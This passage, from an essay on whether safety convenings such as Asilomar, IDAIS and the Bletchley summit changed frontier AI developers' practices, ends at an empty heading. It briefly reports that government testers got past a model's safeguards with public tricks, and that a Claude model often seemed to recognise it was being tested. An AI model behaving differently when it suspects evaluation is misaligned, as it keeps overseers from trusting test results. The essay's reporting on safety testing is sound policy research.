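# Whether deliberative convenings change the safety practices of frontier AI developers

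## What counts as a convening, and how its influence can be traced

A convening is an organised meeting, or a series of them, at which people exchange reasons and produce something together, such as a statement, a set of promises, a draft code or a list of recommendations. It usually has no power to bind anyone. Since 2015, governments, universities, charities and technology companies have held many convenings on the safety of artificial intelligence. Much of this effort has focused on frontier developers, the small group of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some of these meetings ended in promises that the companies signed. It is harder to find out whether the companies then behaved differently because of the meeting. Political scientists who study treaties and citizens' assemblies have faced the same problem for about thirty years.

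Which developers count as "frontier" is a matter of convention. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers any developer of a model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law's text appears in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers by any definition.

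### The practices at issue

Testing before release means searching a model for dangerous abilities before customers can use it, for example by checking whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes its framework's principle as "if-then": if a model passes a certain level of capability, stricter safeguards must follow. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The earliest framework dates from September 2023.

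Eleven of the twelve cover the security of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Outside access lets people who do not work for the developer examine a model, ideally before release. They may be academics, auditors or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report the most serious incidents, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

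The most costly practice is delaying or withholding a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. A pause pledge is a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below a stated threshold. Outsiders can observe some safety practices far more easily than others, since anyone can read a framework on a company's website but few people can inspect how its servers are secured.

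### Kinds of convening

Two things separate one kind of convening from another: who takes part, and who has to answer what comes out.

| Kind | Who takes part | Usual output | Who must answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | Researchers, sometimes company staff | Statement or report | Nobody, unless a government commissioned it |
| Government summit | Ministers, officials, executives | Declaration or voluntary commitments | The signatories, before public opinion only |
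| Multistakeholder drafting process | Companies, academics and civil society groups, under an official body | Code or standard | The official body, which approves it or not, and the companies, which sign it or not |
| Citizens' panel | Members of the public, usually picked by lot | Recommendations | The body that commissioned it, if it promised a reply |
| Closed meeting of executives | Company heads, sometimes with officials or a host | A promise, or nothing public | The participants themselves |

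Some convenings fit more than one label. California's Joint Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models was a body of experts, but its work went out as the governor's report, which made it hard for legislators to ignore. Political scientists class citizens' panels as mini-publics. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) describes these as groups that organisers select by lot, often to mirror the population, and that learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public. Assemblies on climate policy typically have 80 to 200 members and an advisory role.

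### From output to decision

Anyone who thinks a convening changed a developer's practice must answer four questions. Is there a documented link from the convening's output to a later decision? Did the developer's conduct change, or only its published text? Did the change last? Would it have happened without the convening?

The best evidence of a link is a dated document in which the decision-maker names the convening. Two of the opening findings in California's SB 53, for example, refer to the working group or its report. A company policy that cited a summit's commitments would be similar evidence. But a citation proves only that the drafters knew of the convening's output and saw some advantage in naming it. A legislator can cite an expert report to support a bill that would have been introduced anyway. Influence can also leave no citation, since a company can adopt an idea without crediting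 its source.

When policy documents don't cite a convening, researchers often compare its recommendations with the final text. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, showed that this can badly mislead, because participants may recommend what policymakers already wanted. In 2017, forty Brussels residents picked by lot spent four days producing 74 ideas for the region's ten-year mobility plan. Fifty-five of the ideas, or 74%, matched something in the final plan. Vrydagh then compared the ideas with the plan's first version and with what the minister's party and the governing coalition had already said they wanted. Forty-four of the ideas fitted that existing agenda. Of the thirty new ideas, seven made it into the first version in full.

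Interviews with seven insiders reduced even that figure, because the officials who drafted the plan could not remember learning anything new from the panel. Yet all seven insisted that the panel had mattered. It showed that ordinary residents backed the plan while the press was attacking the department behind it, and the officials used that support to defend their project. Comparing texts would not have revealed this. But officials would be expected to say that a panel that agreed with them had mattered, and Vrydagh concedes that some may have overstated the importance of certain institutions.

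Insiders' accounts of AI policy need the same caution. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months. METR traces the concept to its own work that year. Both accounts can be right, and the idea does not come from a convening in either account.

It is harder to establish whether companies changed their conduct, because most of the evidence is text they wrote themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government, counting only what each company had disclosed. Eleven scored zero on the security of model weights, but some of those eleven may protect their weights well without disclosing how. The method can also be too generous, as many companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated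 sound and images only because they made no models of that sort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them.

A developer's written policy can also change while its practices stay the same. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. This weakened its promises about later, more capable models, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company lowered none of its existing protections.

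The same episode shows why it is hard to judge how long a change lasts. The pledge had stood since September 2023, and a researcher who checked in 2025 would have recorded a lasting change. But a promise is easy to keep until the situation it describes arrives. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they note that a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The practical remedy is to keep every dated version and compare the wording, because the number of revisions does not show whether they strengthened or weakened the policy. METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists when each was published and last updated. Anthropic's framework had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July of that year, with a changelog going back to the original.

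### Compliance and influence

Suppose a developer called Alder decides in January to give outside testers six weeks with its next model. It hires them and sets the money aside. In May Alder's chief executive attends a summit and signs a promise to allow at least four weeks. In September the testers get their six weeks. Alder would get full marks on any scorecard of whether it kept its promise, but the summit did not change its testing.

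A second company, Birch, had planned no outside testing. It signs the same promise but does only three weeks of testing. Birch has broken its promise, but without the summit it would have done no outside testing. Measuring compliance means comparing what a company did with what it promised, while measuring influence means comparing what it did with what it would have done without the promise, which nobody can observe directly.

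Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the classic statement of this point about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. Other scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had inferred that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states tend to choose treaties that are easy to keep. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it requires the parties to change what they would otherwise have done. By this measure, the summit's promise had a depth of zero for Alder and four weeks for Birch.

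Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what would have happened without an agreement from conditions when it was signed, or from the trend in the years before. Neither is reliable for AI, because models change so quickly that a company might double its testing within a year for its own reasons.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories often cannot isolate an agreement's effect, as von Stein (2005) explains in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. If doctors let people choose whether to take a drug and then compare the health of takers and refusers, they cannot separate the drug's effect from people's reasons for taking it. She studied an obligation under the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict certain foreign payments. Signatories did restrict payments less. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and the fall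 began about four years before they signed. Once she accounted for the unobserved reasons that lead states to sign, the obligation itself seemed to constrain them very little.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, disputes her statistical method and also argues that a treaty can both attract states that were already willing to comply and constrain them, so evidence for one effect does not rule out the other. That seems right, but it leaves the size of each effect open. Statistical corrections for selection are hardly available here because there are so few frontier developers. Wang and colleagues faced a small version of this selection problem. The seven companies that signed the White House promises first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and the researchers guess that the early signers' business practices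 already fitted the promises better. Companies that never signed may also copy the new norm, which would make a convening look less influential than it was when signers are compared with non-signers.

Timing can also be evidence of influence. If several companies publish frameworks in the weeks before a summit's deadline, the deadline probably had some effect, though it may only have changed when they announced work they had already finished. Changes made before a signature are also ambiguous. The IMF habitually pressed its members to remove restrictions before signing, so the years of consultation may have had much more effect than the signature. Negotiations before a summit could likewise influence companies more than signing does.

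The remaining option is to reconstruct each decision separately. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* sets out a method for asking whether the decision would have occurred without the process, tracing the steps from one to the other, and weighing how strongly each piece of evidence favours one answer over the other. Pfeffer applied this method to 488 recommendations from six European climate assemblies, using more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys. Three of the assemblies had no impact on policy decisions and two had very little. Among the recommendations without impact, about four in ten added little to what governments were already doing or planning, as in Alder's case.

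### Three views of what convenings do

One view is that convenings set expectations that later become law, because even a voluntary promise gives legislators a practice to cite and wording to use. California's SB 53 fits this view. Legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was uneven and the state should therefore make it mandatory. Williams and Freund also call company frameworks a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The path from voluntary text to statute is well documented, but the evidence that convenings contributed to it is weaker, because the first frameworks came from companies.

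Sceptics argue that convenings ratify what companies already intended to do and give them credit for it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, supports this view in one important case, reporting that the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Wang and colleagues warn that a company can use a public promise to give the illusion of significant action while changing nothing. The sceptics' argument is strong for the leading companies but weaker for the laggards, which may have to change a great deal to meet commitments based on the leaders' practice. Ratifying an existing plan can also have practical value. The Brussels officials learned nothing from their panel but still found its endorsement useful in getting the plan through.

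On the third view, convenings matter only when an authority backs them. Pfeffer found that impact came mainly from the French climate assembly, whose proposals the president had promised to send to parliament or a referendum "without filter". Even there, only about one recommendation in three had any impact, often in a weakened form. Downs and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that agreements requiring larger changes need heavier penalties to hold. In their model of two states that would otherwise set tariffs at 100%, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each state knows that cheating will bring two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

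The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made a similar argument. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, both have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, would object that parties usually fail to comply because the text is ambiguous or they lack the means, and that openness and consultation remedy this better than punishment does. It is also hard to credit a convening when an authority does back it, since a president or legislature already determined to act might have done so without one.

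## Expert workshops, from Asilomar in 1975 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume some experiments they had paused because of the possible danger. Government rules followed, and people who want caution in other sciences have cited the meeting ever since. According to *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace studied the conference to check whether the familiar story is true and to learn what it might teach people worried about AI. The story is true in outline, but it often leaves out how much depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the research.

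### The pause and the rules that followed

By 1973 researchers could easily join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee also called for an international meeting and asked NIH to appoint advisers and write guidelines. NIH set up the advisory committee that October, four months before the meeting.

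Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructed what happened from tapes and interviews. He was an insider who ran NIH when it issued its rules. The pause changed work in some laboratories. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, told colleagues that he would stop experiments already under way. Agreement at Asilomar was far from certain. James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about their legal liability if someone fell ill, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their work. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and around noon the next day only four or five people voted against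 it.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. Its central rule was that precautions should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
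| Low | Creates new kinds of organism, but probably no more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Could well produce something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened host organisms |
| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, rigorously tested hosts |

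The biologists agreed to defer some experiments that were too dangerous even for the top level, including copying DNA from the most dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. They expected to move experiments up or down the scale as they learned more. Today's AI safety frameworks follow a similar logic. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its 2023 framework on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, which work in the same way.

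NIH's advisers adopted the provisional statement immediately after the conference as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. They then debated three drafts of permanent guidelines, while a second committee, with added members from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental protection, advised on the balance of risk and benefit. On 23 June 1976, NIH announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors from that day (NIH, 1976). The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar terms they replaced, and NIH sent them to about 25,000 people and institutions. The original version bound nobody else (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A committee of federal agencies later agreed that researchers funded by any of those agencies must also comply.

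Much of the rules' force came from money, because laboratories that depended on federal grants could hardly ignore their funder. The conference's own contribution is harder to judge. It had a documented influence on the rules, since the advisers adopted its text, and the effect lasted. According to Fredrickson there was no substantial relaxation until the end of 1978, and parts of the original consensus were still in the guidelines in 1990. But NIH had begun the work before the conference met. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's campaign newsletter *Spineless again*, argues that the organisers designed the meeting to support NIH's earlier decision to develop voluntary controls. Even if she is right, the biologists supplied much of the content, and Berg's committee had asked NIH to act before it began. The scientists probably led NIH to act sooner, and NIH's backing gave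 their proposals a force that a request to colleagues would have lacked.

The guidelines did not bind private companies, which took no grants. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that commercial work came to account for at least 95% of the technique's use. Local governments around Boston filled the gap. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board recommended stricter rules than NIH's. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules, and Scheffler found that biotechnology firms had come to welcome them because investors and neighbours then knew what to expect. Like those firms, frontier AI developers raise their own money, so no research agency can stop their work by withholding a grant.

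### What the organisers left out

Berg chose the final list of guests himself, and historians have criticised both the list and the agenda. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a leading molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no one there either, but its members sent an open letter arguing that scientists should not make such decisions without the public. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said that most participants read the letter and threw it away.

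David Baltimore, opening the Asilomar meeting for the organisers, said that the new technique was possibly the most potent yet for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group had wanted to call for a treaty banning military use. According to Wright's study of the tapes, several participants tried on the last morning to add a statement that some experiments should never be done, and Berg and Baltimore resisted. They ended with a milder sentence that did not rule out such experiments in future. Another historian, Charles Weiner, complained that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends", in words reprinted by the campaign site GMWatch.

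The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days. A sentence about weapons probably would not have changed much either, because the Soviet Union had already begun using recombinant DNA to develop them and continued despite a treaty. Excluding the public caused clearer problems. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, court actions and angry town meetings after the scientists thought they had settled the matter.

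### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting. The organisers had condensed earlier reports into a draft list of principles and revised it after surveying the guests. At the 2017 meeting, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing rival versions, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that this produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

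A threshold that high favours wording that few people object to. Under the fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under the twenty-second, systems that can improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The principles give developers no test to run and no criterion for stopping, whereas a biologist in 1975 could look up whether an experiment needed gloves or an air lock. Some signatories had mixed feelings. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on AI, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon.

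The signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also counted research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among its supporters. They endorsed the principles as individuals, which did not commit their employers to anything. California's legislature backed the principles in August 2018. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this a historic step but acknowledged that the principles were not enforceable policies. The resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), expresses support for them as "guiding values" and requires only that a clerk send copies to its author. More than six years later, California Assembly staff analysed a virtually identical measure that would have expressed continued support.

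The best candidate for influence on a developer is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) The promise resembles the fifth principle but is much more specific. As with the Brussels mobility panel, the resemblance proves little, because people who already feared a race could have written either text. The promise has not lasted. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside.

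### The Oxford workshop and GPT-2

A month after the AI meeting at Asilomar, a smaller group met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. *Bad actors and AI*, a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the dates as 19 and 20 February. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired the meeting, and the guests came from AI, cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The agenda included automated hacking and targeted propaganda.

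The report took another year. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the threats and proposed ways to prevent them. One recommendation was that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risk of misuse before publishing. The report ran to 100 pages and had 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, 2018). They included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Amodei later became the head of Anthropic. In *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), OpenAI presented the report as its own work with partners.

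Almost exactly a year later, OpenAI had a chance to try this with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Over the next nine months it released larger versions, a process it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between versions left time to study risks and benefits.

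The clearest connection between the Oxford workshop and GPT-2 is that some of the same people worked on both. By 2019 Brundage had moved to OpenAI, and he and Clark both helped write the report on GPT-2's release. OpenAI's stated reason for caution was also the subject of the workshop. This doesn't show that the workshop caused the decision, because OpenAI's staff helped write the 2018 report and may have brought their worries about publication to the project rather than taken them from it. OpenAI was also unsure of its choice. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) quotes the company's admission that it might not be "the right decision today". It seems that the workshop and the year of writing gave a few people at OpenAI a worked-out case for holding a model back, and that those people were in a position to act on it.

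Staged release changed what developers did, at least for a while. OpenAI held back the weights of a finished model and gave outside researchers time to study it, including a team at the University of Texas that examined whether its output could be detected. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item on OpenAI's report, mentions five groups that had replicated the full model, some of which also chose to release theirs in stages. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already released. That could mean the danger was exaggerated or that the delay helped, and the staged release gave no way to tell which.

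Even people who had worked on the 2018 report differed over OpenAI's release strategy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had partnered on the report, said the strategy "could have been much better" whether or not withholding the model was right. Peter Eckersley, one of the report's authors, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had been "a useful experiment". Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, objected that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

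In August 2019 OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that staged release, together with sharing models with partners, would be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". OpenAI completed the staged release of GPT-2 in November. According to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, others had released larger models by then, but the company kept to its plan to give the field a complete test case. It did not repeat the process with its next major model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 through an online interface it controlled. It never published GPT-3's weights. Companies still often widen access to a model step by step, but OpenAI no longer ends that process by publishing the weights of its leading models. Keeping the weights private gives a developer more control over misuse than delaying their release does. It also gives the developer something to sell, so the change can't be attributed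 to safety alone.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Since 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Diplomats call such talks "track II", meaning that nobody present officially represents a government. *International AI safety dialogues*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's (IAPS) guide for organisers, says that most participants in such dialogues have a technical background. That helps them agree about risks, but few can commit a government or a company to anything.

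The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house, on 18–20 October 2023, less than two weeks before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the organisers as FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called on developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training and deploying a system. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said that if they could not do that, they could not build or deploy their systems, "Full stop", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

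The group turned this into a list in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also says that no system should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.AI. Officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but that account comes from FAR.AI, which helped found the series.

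The Venice meeting that September discussed enforcement. Its participants proposed that states prepare jointly for AI emergencies, that developers show strong evidence of safety before deploying models above set thresholds, and that governments fund independent research on verification. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. Hinton and Yao met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A summary on the IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, again stresses international cooperation.

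The red lines have drawn attention. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites both the Ditchley and the Beijing statements. At the Seoul summit, two months after the Beijing meeting, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, urged governments to seek consensus on red lines for AI. But neither the citation nor the appeal shows a company, a Chinese industry body or a government research funder acting on the red lines.

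The dates also count against a large effect on the companies' frameworks. The first framework, Anthropic's, came out a month before the scientists met at Ditchley and six months before they agreed on the red lines. Several frameworks cover the same dangers as the red lines, such as help with biological weapons and systems that operate without human control, but the dialogues can't have been the origin of the frameworks. They could have influenced later versions.

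The differences from 1974 may explain why the red lines have been harder to put into practice. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in experiments that they and their friends were doing, and could begin by stopping their own. Most of the scientists at the dialogues do not run a frontier developer, so they were asking other people to accept limits, in an industry with no equivalent of NIH and far more money at stake.

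The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, was more modest. It came from a separate conference that the Singapore government hosted in April, with more than 100 participants from eleven countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed on what to study rather than on red lines, and grouped the research into three broad areas: how to build trustworthy systems, how to assess their risks, and how to monitor and control them after deployment. Companies and governments can agree to these priorities without giving anything up, which makes them easier to adopt. Their influence is harder to detect, however, because the big developers were already working in all three areas.

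## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and government testing of models

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives attending. Unlike the scientists at Ditchley Park, who could speak only for themselves, the participants included people who could speak for governments and companies. Among them were then US Vice President Kamala Harris, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and OpenAI head Sam Altman, according to Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. China also sent a delegation.

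The summit and the weeks before it produced four outputs, which differed in who agreed to them and how demanding they were for developers.

| Output | Who agreed to it | What it asked of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies, 27 October | Seven companies, at the UK government's request | A description of their practices in nine areas |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries, including China, and the European Union | Openness about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities |
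| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | Ten countries and the European Union, without China, and nine companies | Cooperation with governments in testing their next models |
| Mandate for a scientific report, 2 November | The countries attending | Nothing |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that build them. But they only encouraged those companies to be open about their plans. They set no test, threshold or deadline, so there was little in the declaration for a developer to violate. Getting the United States and China to sign the same statement about catastrophic risk was a diplomatic achievement, and the promise to meet again in 2024 led to the later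 summits.

*Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government's account, lists further measures that some participants suggested: turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and in some circumstances presuming a model dangerous until someone proves it safe. Bengio and Russell had called for something close to that last rule at Ditchley. The participants deferred all of these ideas to the next summits, in South Korea and France.

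### The companies' safety policies

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Her department's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas they had to cover, which ranged from the security of model weights to the labelling of AI-generated material. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI replied on 27 October. The government published a list of 42 good practices the same day. The most demanding came under responsible capability scaling, the government's term for adopting a safety framework. They included deciding in advance whom to tell about a risk and when to slow or pause work. The government said in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that companies did not have to follow the list.

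Fifteen researchers then checked the replies of six companies, all but Inflection, against the list. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave two points for a practice a company clearly met, one for a practice it might meet and none for a practice it failed to meet. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic got 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. None of the six invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none met the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers suspected that this practice was too vague.

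These scores measure documents rather than conduct. Anthropic, for example, lost points partly because it took a question about training data to mean only its users' data. A high score also doesn't show that the government's request changed anything, since the government based its list partly on what some companies were already doing. MIRI, in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), set a higher standard than the government had. It judged none of the policies "close to adequate", though it thought most of the companies were doing better than just denying the main risks. It also faulted the government for not requesting independent risk assessments.

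The replies were new, and their link to the summit is documented because the government specifically requested them and published them together. Their most important content was older. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had a published scaling policy, which it had released in September. Google DeepMind was still preparing one. OpenAI had just announced a team to write its own, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished work. OpenAI published its framework in December. The summit may have sped up its publication, but Anthropic's example may have done so too.

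### An agreement to test

The summit's most consequential output was an understanding about testing, which British officials described more strongly than its text warrants. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate models before and after release. No company promised to provide a specific model by a set date, and nobody defined what access testers would get.

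The chair's summary is firmer, recording that companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models, and that governments and companies agreed to "state-led testing" before release. The UK government told the press that judging the safety of frontier models would no longer be up to the companies alone. Donelan later described the result to a UK Parliament committee as a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" and confirmed that no AI bill was coming in that session.

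The statement also gave the main role to the government of the country where a developer builds its models, which for most of the companies present was the United States. Britain had created a testing body, but it had also signed a text that left American companies some room to say that they answered to the US government.

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released models without first giving Britain's AI Safety Institute access to them. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had provided access before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without British testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that as an American company it should have to comply only with American rules. People at other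 companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets and delay launches.

The nonprofit concluded that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that hurt their business. Readers of the newsletter questioned whether the companies had made a firm commitment. One suspected that the agreement was only the vague statement on testing. Another replied that none of the companies had offered that defence when reporters asked. Company leaders most likely gave an informal assurance whose details nobody settled. If so, they broke the spirit of the understanding but no written term.

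### The first tests

Access improved over the rest of 2024. Britain and the United States had agreed that spring to coordinate their tests, according to GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*. In June Anthropic announced that it had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute before release and that the institute had shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced during the Bletchley summit. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. By November the British institute had tested 16 models, according to Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That count isn't limited to tests before release, so it doesn't show that developers kept their promises in all 16 cases.

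The first joint test covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff from the British and American institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past them in most cases. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. In December they published a similar study of OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested both models before release, as the Bletchley participants had envisaged, but neither study indicates that a finding delayed a launch.

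The institutes' findings also began to appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the British testers had observed that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently with real users. Publishing such findings makes the testing more visible, although the company still chooses what goes in the card.

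### Changes that followed a test

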